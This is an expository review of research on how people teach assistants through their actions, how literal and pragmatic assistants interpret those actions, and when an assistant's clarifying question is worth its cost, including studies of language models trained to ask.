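Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compared people who perform a task with people who show it to somebody else. Their model of teaching has three steps. A person who is just doing the task is noisily rational, meaning that she chooses better actions more often and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. An observer who assumes this uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function R from her path. A person who is showing the task works out what that observer would infer, and picks a path with probability

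P_show(path | R) ∝ P_observer(R | path)^α,

where a larger α means that she concentrates more on the most informative paths.

Suppose there are two goals, X and Y, and two equally short routes to X. The inner route passes nearer to Y than the outer one does. Someone heading for X takes each route with probability 0.45, while someone heading for Y takes the outer route with probability 0.02 and the inner route with probability 0.08. The same pattern holds in reverse for the routes to Y. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, seeing someone take the outer route raises the probability that their goal is X to 0.96, and seeing them take the inner route raises it to only 0.85. With α at 10, someone showing that their goal is X takes the outer route about 77 per cent of the time, even though the inner route is just as short.

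The experimenters recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded one because of missing data. Each person moved around a grid with three possible goals. The "do" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while the "show" group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, the show group took the route that better revealed the goal an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the do group. The show group also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

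Reaching a goal reveals what the goal was, so the route these people chose could add little information. In an assistance game, a signal has no value if it can't change what the assistant does. These people signalled anyway, with no obvious disadvantage to themselves.

In the second experiment, participants had more to teach. Another 60 people (58 in the analysis) crossed a grid to reach a yellow tile worth points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), giving eight possible reward functions. Every participant knew which colours were safe. The experimenters told the "show" group that a partner would watch their path and then use what it revealed on a different grid, and that the partner's points would be added to their own bonus. This payoff is close to the one in an assistance game, with a human learner in place of the assistant.

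People who were showing visited a wider variety of safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used plain white ones. They also recrossed tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for people just doing the task. This looping would be pointless for somebody who only wanted to reach the yellow tile, but an observer can learn from it that the tiles are safe.

Ho and colleagues then fed the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which treats every path as an ordinary attempt at the task. The algorithm recovered the true reward function better from showing than from doing. So a literal assistant, which interprets every action as an expert demonstration, can benefit from teaching even though it doesn't model the person as a teacher. A pragmatic assistant, which interprets actions as chosen partly to inform it, could in principle learn more from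 the same actions.

Not everyone who is asked to teach does so. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) reanalysed the coloured-tile data person by person. For 70.0 per cent of those asked to teach, the better fit was a pedagogic model, in which people choose actions partly to inform the learner. The rest were better described by a literal model, in which people simply do the task. The literal model was also the better fit for 89.7 per cent of those asked only to do the task.

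### What people will pay to teach

The tile experiment leaves out sacrifice, the most important part of the paperclip game. Participants lost no points for taking extra steps or walking on safe tiles, so they could take an informative route without lowering their score, and the two groups won about the same number of points. The experiment is good evidence that people inform a learner when they lose nothing by it, but it doesn't show how much they would give up to do so.

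Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, ran an experiment in which people could lose points by informing a learner. Eighty people crossed grids to reach a tile worth 50 points, losing 1 point for every step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles sometimes carried them over the next tile. The jumpers worked three times in four on some rounds ("strong") and one time in four on others ("weak"). The 41 people in the "show" group knew that a partner would watch and then say whether the jumpers were strong or weak. They won 50 points if the partner was right and lost 50 if the partner was wrong.

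A jump from a strong tile towards a red one loses 2.5 points in penalties on average. The partner's answer makes a difference of 100 points, so the jump is worth taking for its message alone if it raises the probability of a correct answer by more than 2.5 percentage points. People who were showing jumped more often than people who were doing the task, and a larger share of their jumps were risky. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high for people who were showing.

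Ho and colleagues tested whether the jumps helped observers by showing recordings to 320 other people. Observers of someone who was showing had more than twice the odds of judging the jumpers correctly. In a similar test with the coloured tiles, their odds were about 1.5 times as high. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by a further factor of 1.14 with the tiles but made no difference with the jumpers.

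The demonstrators in all these experiments believed they were teaching people. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) studied people who thought they were teaching a machine. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Across five studies, some participants were told that their decisions would train an AI to play. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, with $1 to $6 at stake, according to WashU Arts & Sciences, part of the researchers' university. The people who thought they were training an AI held out for a fair share more often, even when it cost them money.

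This is the closest of the human studies to the paperclip game in one respect, because people gave up money to influence what a machine would do later. It fits badly in another, because their behaviour stayed changed after the researchers told them that no AI was learning from them any more. A person who teaches as a best response would stop once the lesson had no value. Participants may have continued out of habit, or they may have come to care more about fairness for its own sake. Either way, an assistant that treated every sacrifice as a deliberate lesson would sometimes be wrong.

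People also adjust their teaching to the learner. In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* (2014), Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues found in a user study that a robot's feedback changed how people moved when demonstrating an action to it. Holding back can teach too. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes a user who doesn't click on a video she would like to watch, because she expects the recommendation system to respond by suggesting more like it. She gives up a little enjoyment now for better suggestions later, which is the same tradeoff as making one of each at θ = 0.49.

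### Why her signal need not be costly

Economists also study actions that people take for what they reveal, but in their best-known examples the action has to take effort because some people want to give a false impression. Suppose an able job applicant is worth 100 to an employer and a less able one is worth 60, and both want to be paid 100. Getting a difficult certificate takes effort worth 20 to the able applicant and 50 to the other. If the employer pays 100 to anyone with the certificate and 60 to anyone without it, the able applicant has a reason to get one, since she gains 40 in pay for effort worth 20. The less able applicant would lose 10 by doing the same. If the certificate took no effort, both would get it, and the employer would learn nothing from it about their ability.

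In an assistance game with one person, that person has no reason to mislead the assistant. Someone with θ at 0.2 who made one of each to appear nearly indifferent would earn 51 instead of 73.6. The assistant can therefore trust what she shows it without requiring her to give something up to prove it. Once an assistant serves several people who want different things, one of them may gain by misleading it.

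Suppose the person in the paperclip game could also send the assistant a free note that reads "make both". At θ = 0.49 she could then make two staples, attach the note, and earn 1.02 + 50 = 51.02. The assistant would have good reason to follow the note, because only people for whom 50 of each is the best batch would want to send it. Economists call free messages of this kind *cheap talk*. The receiver may be right to ignore them when interests conflict, but here the interests coincide completely. Without the note, she gives up 0.02 because making office supplies is her only way to tell the assistant anything, and this loss does nothing to make her more believable. In the kitchen, saying "milk" would likewise raise the average payoff from 9.7 to 10.

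People can sometimes teach better by describing what they want than by demonstrating it, but this advantage depends on whether teacher and learner see the same things. *Show or Tell?* (2020) describes a cooperative teaching game in which language suffered more than demonstration when the two perceived their surroundings differently, though demonstration was worse at conveying nuance. A person whose assistant has a different view of the room may do better by pointing at the jug or picking it up, but then have trouble showing that she wants only a drop of milk.

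Shared interests also don't determine what a message means. In one equilibrium of the kitchen example, the jug means "no milk". Ho and colleagues argue in *Communication in Action* that a demonstration gets its meaning from the ordinary purpose of the action. Someone who likes staples would make two staples anyway, so an observer who sees this can start by guessing that the person likes staples. A signal with no ordinary purpose, such as a tap on the table, needs a convention to give it meaning.

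Taking a risk can be informative even when nobody would lie. A jump towards a red tile suggests that the jumper expects to clear it, since otherwise she would be losing points needlessly. The risk is part of the evidence only for an observer who considers why she took it. Ho and colleagues simulated one demonstrator who planned for such an observer and another who planned for an observer that could only count how often jumps worked. Both jumped more than someone who was only doing the task, but only the demonstrator who expected the observer to consider her reasons took more risky jumps, as the human participants did.

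## How an assistant reads actions as messages

A person who teaches through her actions relies on the assistant to interpret them in a certain way, and the assistant can learn more if it takes this into account. Suppose a teacher wants to convey "even numbers" with three examples. Ho and colleagues point out in *Showing versus Doing* that 2, 18 and 202 are better examples than 2, 2 and 2, which would probably suggest "the number 2". A learner who knows that the teacher is choosing helpful examples can also rule out "any whole number", because the teacher would then have included an odd one.

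Each step in this reasoning builds on a simpler one. Lazarski and Fisac separate four levels and work through them in a block-building task.

### Four levels, one tower

A person and her assistant are building one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. She adds a block, and then the assistant adds the last one. For goal A, both new blocks go at the side, while for goal B, one goes at the side and one on top. Each correct placement earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

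| She places, then the assistant places | Payoff if she wants A | Payoff if she wants B |
|---|---|---|
| side, side | 2 | 0 |
| side, top | 0 | 2 |
| top, side | 0 | 2 |
| top, top | −2 | 0 |

Only she knows the goal. Let b be the probability that the assistant gives to A beforehand, and suppose it is 0.25.

**The person acting as if alone** is noisily rational. She chooses an action with probability

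π_0(a_H | s; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q_0(s, a_H; θ)),

where Q_0 is the most she could earn by taking that action and then finishing the job herself. The larger β is, the more reliably she picks the best action. If β is very large, she always places her block at the side when she wants A. When she wants B, she can place the two blocks in either order, so she starts at the side half the time.

**The literal assistant** assumes that she behaves like this and applies Bayes' rule:

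b_1(θ | a_H) ∝ π_0(a_H | s; θ) · b(θ).

After a placement at the side, its belief in A is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b),

which is 0.40 when b is 0.25. Lazarski and Fisac call this value an inference ceiling. Assuming that she is more rational can't raise it, because the calculation already assumes that she never makes a mistake. The ceiling exists because the same action is also a best action for B. In general, if an action is one of k equally good best actions for the true goal and one of m for the only alternative, the belief in the true goal can rise no higher than mb/(mb + k(1 − b)).

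With a belief of 0.40 that she wants A, the assistant expects 1.2 from placing its block on top and 0.8 from placing it at the side, so it places it on top and completes B. If she puts her own block on top, the assistant becomes certain that she wants B and completes it by placing a block at the side. Someone who wants A therefore gets B whatever she does. The same happens for any starting belief b below 1/3, because the ceiling is then below one half. Lazarski and Fisac describe this assistant as incorrigible in the short term. The restriction to the short term matters because the ceiling applies to a single observation. If she wanted A again and the assistant started the next tower with a belief of 0.40, another placement at the side would raise it to 0.57, and the assistant would build A.

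**The pedagogic person** predicts how the literal assistant will respond to each of her actions:

π_2(a_H | s, b; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q_2(s, b, a_H; θ)).

Here Q_2 is her expected payoff once she allows for that response. Foresight doesn't help her choose a placement if she imagines a literal assistant that never makes a mistake, because that assistant builds B regardless. She earns 0 if she wants A and 2 if she wants B, wherever she puts her block. Lazarski and Fisac break the tie by having her imagine a literal assistant that is itself noisily rational. Let x be the probability that this assistant answers a side placement with another side placement, and y the probability that it answers a top placement with another top placement.

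| Her action | Expected payoff if she wants A | Expected payoff if she wants B |
|---|---|---|
| side | 2x | 2(1 − x) |
| top | −2y | 2(1 − y) |

If the assistant's rationality parameter is 1, x is about 0.40 and y about 0.12. The assistant is more likely to depart from B after a side placement because it is then less sure that the person wants B. So someone who wants A does better by placing at the side (0.80 against −0.24), and someone who wants B now does better by placing on top (1.76 against 1.20).

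**The pragmatic assistant** uses her pedagogic policy in Bayes' rule:

b_3(θ | a_H) ∝ π_2(a_H | s, b; θ) · b(θ).

A person who always takes her best action would have placed her block on top if she wanted B. So if she places it at the side, the assistant becomes certain that she wants A, however unlikely that was beforehand, as long as b was above zero. The assistant then places its own block at the side, which completes A.

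The pragmatic assistant can be certain only if the person never makes a mistake. Its belief after a side placement is about 0.86 if her β is 5, and about 0.40, no better than the literal ceiling, if her β is 1. The result also depends on how error-prone she imagines the assistant to be. Raising the imagined assistant's parameter from 1 to 10 reduces the advantage of signalling B from 0.56 to 0.04, a difference so small that only a very careful person would act on it.

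The example is also a weaker test of inference than it seems. After a top placement, the pragmatic assistant is certain of B and completes it by placing its block at the side, so it places its block there in both cases. A machine that always did this, without making any inference, would earn just as much with a pedagogic person, because she chooses the shape. A harder test would be a game in which different signals required different responses.

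### When one round is enough

The chain could continue, with a person who foresees the pragmatic assistant and an assistant who foresees her. Lazarski and Fisac prove that there is no need to go further in games that meet two conditions:

- Every goal has its own signals. None of the pedagogic person's best actions for one goal is also a best action for another.
- Signalling is free. After any of these actions, an assistant that knew the goal could still reach the highest payoff possible for that goal.

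The proof starts from the condition on signals, under which a fully rational person's action reveals the goal at once. From then on, the assistant can act as if it had known the goal from the start. Because the signal did not reduce their reward, the two get as much as they would have with a fully informed assistant. No pair of policies can do better, so their policies are optimal and therefore an equilibrium. Lazarski and Fisac also give a procedure that checks both conditions in time proportional to the number of goals times the person's number of actions times the assistant's.

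The conditions are strict and require at least as many actions as goals. This rules out the paperclip game, where only three possible demonstrations are available to convey a continuum of preferences. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) points out that even with enough actions, choosing the single best action for each goal may not distinguish every goal from the others. Lazarski and Fisac leave for later work the case where one action is best for several goals, and so narrows down the possible goals without identifying which one the person has.

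The kitchen example fails too, because fetching the jug lowers the payoff by 1. The chain of reasoning also leads to the equilibrium worth 7 instead of the one worth 9.7. A person acting as if alone has no reason to fetch the jug, however she takes her coffee, so the literal assistant learns nothing from seeing her fetch it. The pedagogic person foresees this and leaves the jug in the fridge, and the pragmatic assistant pours black coffee. This kind of reasoning can sharpen a meaning that an action already has, but fetching the jug has no meaning to begin with.

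### A reading that agrees with itself

For games in which one round isn't enough, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, look for a fixed point, where the person's policy and the assistant's interpretation are each right given the other. They adapted the idea from Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), who modelled a teacher choosing examples and a learner who knows that the teacher is choosing them, in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*. The model's predictions fitted people's behaviour well in three experiments, in which participants played the teacher or the learner. Fisac and colleagues replaced the teacher's aim of informing the learner well with the shared reward of an assistance game.

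In their version the person sees the assistant's action a_A before choosing her own. Three rules have to hold together:

π_H(a_H | s, b, a_A; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_A; θ)),

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b, a_A; θ) · b(θ),

Q(s, b, a_H, a_A; θ) = R(s, a_H, a_A; θ) + γ · E[Q(s′, b′, a′_H, a′_A; θ)].

The person's choice depends on Q, the total reward the pair can expect. Her choice probabilities determine the assistant's new belief b′, but Q also depends on b′, because a better-informed assistant earns more reward in later rounds. The assistant takes the action with the highest expected Q under its current belief. Fisac and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last round, finding at each step an interpretation and a policy that are consistent with each other.

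The block task can illustrate such a fit if she again moves first and β is 1. Suppose the assistant always places its block at the side. She then starts at the side 88 per cent of the time if she wants A and 12 per cent if she wants B. A side placement raises the assistant's belief in A from 0.25 to 0.71, so placing its own block at the side is the right response. There is another fixed point, in which the assistant always completes B. Her action then makes no difference to her payoff, so she chooses at random and the assistant learns nothing. Its belief stays at 0.25, so completing B is the right response. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed points may not be unique. Lazarski and Fisac's chain picks one out by starting from what she would do alone. They compare this starting point to a focal point, an option that people converge on because it stands out.

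To test the fixed point, Fisac and colleagues simulated a kitchen in which a person and a robot prepare a meal from spinach, tomatoes and bread. Only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread, and the pair earn a reward only if they complete the recipe the person has in mind. In one scenario she wants soup, but the robot at first believes she wants salad, and on her second turn she waits. The pragmatic robot reasons that if she wanted salad and knew it was unsure, she would have added spinach, so it concludes that she wants soup. The literal robot assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe, so it misses the significance of her waiting and never makes the soup.

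They then calculated how often the pair would succeed when there were four recipes, all equally likely at the start.

| How rational the person is | Literal robot, person acting as an expert | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The gain is large, but the comparison changes both the person and the robot at once. Each robot works with the kind of person it expects, so we can't tell from the figures how a pragmatic robot would do with someone who isn't teaching. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found pedagogic people and pragmatic robots in the solutions to larger games, but their results have the same limitation.

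### A teacher who isn't teaching

Milli and Dragan examine what happens when the assistant is wrong about whether the person is teaching it. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a person acting as if alone is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it's allowed. Suppose the grass is initially equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and the robot sees the person take the pavement. By the calculation used for the blocks, a literal robot concludes that the grass is forbidden with probability 2/3, and a pragmatic robot becomes certain of it. The pragmatic robot is overconfident if the person wasn't teaching and took the pavement by chance, while the literal robot is underconfident if she was teaching.

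It would be natural to expect the worse of these errors to depend on the task. Milli and Dragan prove that it doesn't. Let U be the average payoff, H_0 the person acting as if alone, R_0 the literal assistant's best response to her, H_1 the pedagogic person and R_1 the pragmatic assistant's best response to that person. In any game with a shared payoff,

U(H_1, R_1) ≥ U(H_1, R_0) ≥ U(H_0, R_0) ≥ U(H_0, R_1).

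The outer inequalities hold because each assistant is a best response to the person it expects. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal assistant as she would by ignoring it. This is true even if she teaches imperfectly, as long as her teaching doesn't make things worse.

When b = 0.25, the four payoffs for the blocks are 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.25. The last is the lowest because a person who wants B and isn't thinking about the assistant starts at the side half the time, and the pragmatic assistant then builds A.

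Whether a designer should choose the literal assistant depends on how many people teach, so the ranking of the two mismatched pairs isn't enough to decide. In the block task, if a share t of the people who want B signal it by starting on top, and the rest start at random, the pragmatic assistant earns 1.25 + 0.75t on average. This is more than the literal assistant's 1.5 when t is above one third.

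Milli and Dragan therefore turned to real demonstrations, the coloured-tile paths from *Showing versus Doing*. Each assistant had to guess which of eight reward functions a participant had been given. The literal assistant guessed more accurately than the pragmatic one when people were only doing the task. Surprisingly, it also did slightly better when people had been asked to teach, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. The pragmatic assistant did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem was that real people didn't behave as the model assumed.

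Some of that difference came from participants who didn't teach. Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70 per cent of people taught, the share their data suggested. The pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. The pragmatic assistant was still more accurate, so the people who didn't teach can't explain the whole reversal. Real participants must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

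Milli and Dragan tried to improve the assistant's model of people by assuming that each person mixes literal and pedagogic actions. This model predicted the demonstrations far better than either pure model, but the pragmatic assistant that used it inferred no better. They give a small example in which the model that predicts actions better is worse at inferring goals. Three people have goal 1: two take action x and one takes y. Six have goal 2: two take y and four take z. One model has these proportions exactly right. Another differs only in predicting that people with goal 2 take y twice as often as z. The accurate model makes the observed actions four times as probable, yet the wrong one is better at inferring goals if the assistant starts by treating both goals as equally likely. Only y is ambiguous, and two of the three people who took it had goal 2. After y, the wrong model gives goal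 2 a probability of 2/3, which matches that proportion, while the accurate model gives it 1/2.

The example relies on a mistaken prior, since twice as many people have goal 2 as goal 1. With the right prior, the accurate model would also give 2/3. Still, engineers rarely have an exact model or an exact prior, and the example shows that they can't choose between imperfect models by predictive accuracy alone.

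The experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem because it used only one task and one model of teaching. Ho, Littman and colleagues presented that model in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (2018) and chose its settings so that its paths looked broadly like people's. Unlike an assistance game, the model rewards the teacher directly for what the learner believes. Pragmatic reading can also help with these paths, since human observers gained slightly from knowing that the demonstrator was teaching.

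### Influence over the outcome

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant is worth having even if its model of the person is wrong, because it responds more to what she does and so gives her more control over the outcome. In the block task, with the literal assistant at b = 0.25, she gets B wherever she puts her block. With the pragmatic assistant, she can get A by starting at the side or B by starting on top. She has this choice even if she doesn't intend to teach, because it depends only on how the assistant responds.

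Both results hold in the same game because they concern different things. Milli and Dragan compare average payoffs for given ways of behaving, while Lazarski and Fisac consider the outcomes available to a person who could behave differently. Averages also don't show who gains and who loses. Someone who wants A gets 2 from the pragmatic assistant and 0 from the literal one, even if she never thinks about being observed, because she would start at the side anyway. People who want B lose if they don't know that the pragmatic assistant will read starting at the side as a request for A.

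How much this control is worth depends on how rare A is. At b = 0.01, the literal assistant averages 1.98, while the pragmatic assistant averages only 1.01 with people who act as if alone and overtakes the literal one only if about 98 per cent of those who want B signal it. The pragmatic assistant is therefore a poor choice for serving many strangers once each, unless building B for someone who wants A would be a disaster. The control is worth more when the assistant works with the same person every day, because someone who gets the wrong shape once can start on top next time. If b is 1/3 or more, the literal assistant also answers a side placement with another (at exactly 1/3 it is indifferent), so neither assistant has an advantage.

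Lazarski and Fisac's guarantee applies only to games where signals are distinct and free to send, and they tested it in simulation, without human participants. Their broader claim, that pragmatic assistants give people more control however inaccurate the model, is plausible but unproven outside those games. Milli and Dragan's experiment doesn't refute it, because their participants never saw how a learner interpreted their paths, so they couldn't adjust. A direct test would let people work with each assistant for several rounds and measure how quickly they learned to get what they wanted.

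### Adapting to the person

An assistant could also start with one interpretation and change it as it learns what sort of person it is working with. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this. A model received instructions for building with coloured blocks, some of which left out a colour or a number. An instruction might ask for a red stack of three blocks and then a yellow stack of unstated height. Readers normally assume that the yellow stack should also have three. One simulated speaker, Pia, left out a detail only when this kind of assumption was correct. The other, Lisa, was reliable in what she did say, but the usual assumption was wrong for 8 of her 12 incomplete instructions.

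The models earned 10 points for a correct structure and lost 10 for a wrong one. They could also ask a question, which lost them 5 points but always received a correct answer. Asking therefore gave a higher expected score when the chance of guessing correctly was below 75 per cent. The best approach was to ask Lisa about every incomplete instruction and Pia about none.

| Model | Questions to Pia, per 20 instructions | Questions to Lisa, per 20 instructions | Correct structures |
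|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of these 2025 models adjusted its questions much to the speaker. In a separate version without questions, Bila and colleagues had the models rate their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. All three were less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions than about Pia's, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. In an earlier study with the same instructions, people who asked any questions did so in 37.1 per cent of trials with Lisa and 27.5 per cent with Pia, even though nobody answered them. The models' ratings show that they had picked up some of the difference between the speakers, but they made little use of it when deciding whether to ask, and GPT-5.1, which had the largest gap in confidence, never asked Lisa anything.

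## When an assistant asks, waits or controls what the person sees

The 75 per cent threshold for asking in the block-building test by Bila and colleagues came from how the test awarded points, and different scoring would change it. In general, an assistant should ask when the benefit of the answer is greater than the penalty for asking.

### What a question is worth

Let a be the assistant's next action, o the answer it might receive and c the cost of asking. The net value of the question is

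E_o[max_a E(R | a, o)] − max_a E(R | a) − c.

In the first term the assistant can choose a different action for each answer, while in the second it must choose one action now. In the kitchen example, where the person wants black coffee with probability 0.7 and asking reduces the payoff by 1, the net value of asking is 10 − 7 − 1 = 2, so the assistant asks. If it were more than 90 per cent sure of either taste, it would pour without asking.

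Now suppose the assistant sometimes mishears her and gets her answer right with probability r. If it always pours what it hears, it earns 10r on average, so the answer is worth 10(r − 0.7) before subtracting the penalty for asking. Asking still gains 1 at r = 0.9 but only breaks even at r = 0.8. A question has value only if some answer to it would change what the assistant does, so at r = 0.7 or below the answer is worth nothing, even though it may still be informative. For example, if r is 0.65 and the assistant hears "milk", the probability that she wants milk rises from 0.3 to 0.44, but black is still the better choice.

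Whether the assistant should ask depends on the stakes as well as its confidence. If it is 95 per cent sure that she takes milk, her answer is worth only 0.5, too little to justify interrupting her. But suppose the remaining 5 per cent is the chance that she is allergic to milk, and that milky coffee would then be worth −90 instead of 0. Pouring milk is now worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 on average and her answer is worth another 5, so the assistant should ask, even though it is as confident as before. Partly for this reason, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, criticise systems that ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed threshold. They instead had language models weigh the expected gain from a question against the user's effort. In four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36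 utility points when the penalty for interrupting was high.

The cost c is hard to define, and two papers calculate it differently. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) assumes that users set a limit on how many words they are willing to read and write per message. Messages within the limit have a cost of zero, while a 30-word question to someone with a limit of 20 has a cost of 0.5. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) counts the questions and adds penalties for those that are hard to read or unlikely to be useful. It then multiplies the total by λ, the reward that a user would give up to avoid one unit of this cost.

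Suppose one assistant scores 0.80 and takes 4 units of the user's attention, while another scores 0.74 and takes 1 unit. The two are equally good for a user whose λ is 0.06/3 = 0.02, and anyone who values her attention more should prefer the second. Designers don't know a user's λ in advance, so in an assistance game it belongs in θ with her other preferences, and the assistant has to learn how much she minds being asked.

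### Learning and acting in one plan

An assistant also has to decide when to ask questions. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Shah, Freire and colleagues, compares assistance games with reward learning, a more common design that uses two modules. One module questions or observes the person to estimate her reward function. The other chooses actions to maximise reward under that estimate, which may be a probability distribution over reward functions.

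Rohin Shah, the lead author, explained the difference on the podcast TalkRL using a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office, so the robot can't reach her, and it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so the robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants and add it. A reward learner can't make this plan, because it has to finish learning before it starts to act.

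Suppose the right pie is worth 10 points, a wrong one is worth 0, and each question subtracts 1. Alice loses 2 points for each hour she waits after getting home. The crust takes an hour and the rest of the pie takes half an hour.

| Plan | Payoff |
|---|---|
| make the crust, ask Alice when she arrives, add the filling | 10 − 1 − 1 = 8 |
| ask Alice when she arrives, then make the whole pie | 10 − 1 − 3 = 6 |
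| guess, and have a pie ready when she arrives | 10/3 ≈ 3.3 |

The best plan starts with work that is useful whatever she wants. The robot can find this plan only if a single calculation covers both its actions and what it expects to learn.

Shah's other example is a household robot that tries to learn its owner's preferences. It starts with a sensible question, when she likes to eat dinner, then asks what colour she would paint her house, and eventually where she would hide if aliens arrived from Mars. Every answer would give it information about her reward function, so a module that only estimates that function has no reason to skip any of the questions. A robot that plans and learns together can predict that the aliens probably won't come. If a situation has probability p of arising, and asking about it takes effort c, then waiting to see whether it arises reduces the average effort to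 pc. Waiting therefore saves (1 − p)c on average, as long as the owner will be available when the robot needs her answer and the robot hasn't meanwhile done work that her answer would undo.

That last condition is a problem for software agents. Asking about the filling late is safe because the crust doesn't depend on the answer, but software agents build each step on the one before. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested this in more than 6,000 runs by supplying clarifications at chosen points in long tasks. Clarification that came after the middle of a task could make an agent perform worse than if it had never asked.

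An assistant that combines learning with action can also help while it is still learning. In Shah's example, a robot sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie and fetches the mixing bowl. A reward learner might watch her bake from start to finish and help only the next time.

Shah acknowledges that the comparison is fair to reward learning only within limits. If all communication has to come before all action, the two designs are equivalent. He and his colleagues also compared ideal agents, without asking how anyone would build them. A designer could narrow the gap by letting the two modules take turns, so that the robot returned to Alice with questions as they came up. But the learning module would still need access to the other module's plans to choose relevant questions, and the more access it had, the closer the system would come to a single planner.

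Some experimental evidence suggests that trained systems can find such strategies. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), two neural networks collected objects together in a simulated world. Only the network playing the person knew which kind of object earned a point, and every other kind lost one. In a version that penalised movement, the trained assistant earned more of the joint reward than its partner. It had learned to find out what its partner wanted and then do much of the job itself, without being rewarded for finding out.

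### Language models trained to ask

Developers usually train language models with rewards for single replies. These rewards undervalue questions, because a question's benefit comes only after the user answers. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead rewarded each reply based on the conversation that followed. A second language model played a user with a hidden goal and continued the conversation for a few turns. The reward combined task success, a penalty for length, and another model's rating of how interactive the conversation was. This is close to an assistance game with a simulated person.

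In one of their examples, a user asked for a function that would split a text file into words. One reply supplied the code at once, with unrequested steps such as removing common words, and another asked about the details first. The code scored higher for helpfulness. Both replies scored zero for immediate success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the score included the next two or three turns, the question did much better.

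Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and compared the result with the original model and with a version prompted to ask questions. In simulated conversations, the trained model's code passed the tests 13.0 per cent of the time, against 11.0 per cent for the prompted version and 9.3 per cent for the original. They then asked 201 people to write documents, each with one of the three. Relative to the original, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time people spent by 10.4 per cent. People took longest with the prompted version, and one participant complained that it asked "the same questions over and over".

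The interactivity rating directly rewards the model for engaging the user, so these questions, unlike those in the kitchen, don't come purely from a shared goal. But the same ratings worked less well without look-ahead, so foresight seems to have helped too.

Wu and colleagues also gave a version trained only on coding a set of reading questions, some of them ambiguous.

| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when the question is clear |
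|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 52.8% | 27.7% |

The training carried over to a new task, but it also nearly tripled the rate of unnecessary questions. Whether the trained model is an improvement depends on how often requests are ambiguous. Suppose a necessary question brings a net gain of G and an unnecessary one brings a loss of c. The trained model then does better than the original if G is more than about 0.5c when half of all requests are ambiguous, or more than about 4.4c when only one in ten is.

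Newer training methods are better at separating vague requests from clear ones. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a model that asks for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and decides correctly whether to ask in 83.95 per cent of all cases, vague and clear. Models using other methods in the same comparison asked about as often but were less accurate, so a high rate of asking doesn't show that a model asks only when it should.

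Training can also improve the questions themselves. In a study with human users, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) compared an assistant before and after such training. The trained assistant came closer to what the user had in mind and asked fewer yes-or-no questions. It used an average of 2,698 tokens (fragments of text that a model processes) per round, down from 5,563. Among conversations with the same number of questions, it used 1,420 fewer tokens per round, because internal reasoning fell by 1,551 while the text shown to users grew by 131.

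How often a model asks also depends on the software around it. *AM-Bench* (2026) ran five models on 48 tasks with missing or ambiguous information. Each model worked in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. The rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between models. This might mean that models follow conventions about asking instead of estimating how much it would help. But the estimated benefit of asking also varied more between harnesses than between models, so some of the variation may have been appropriate.

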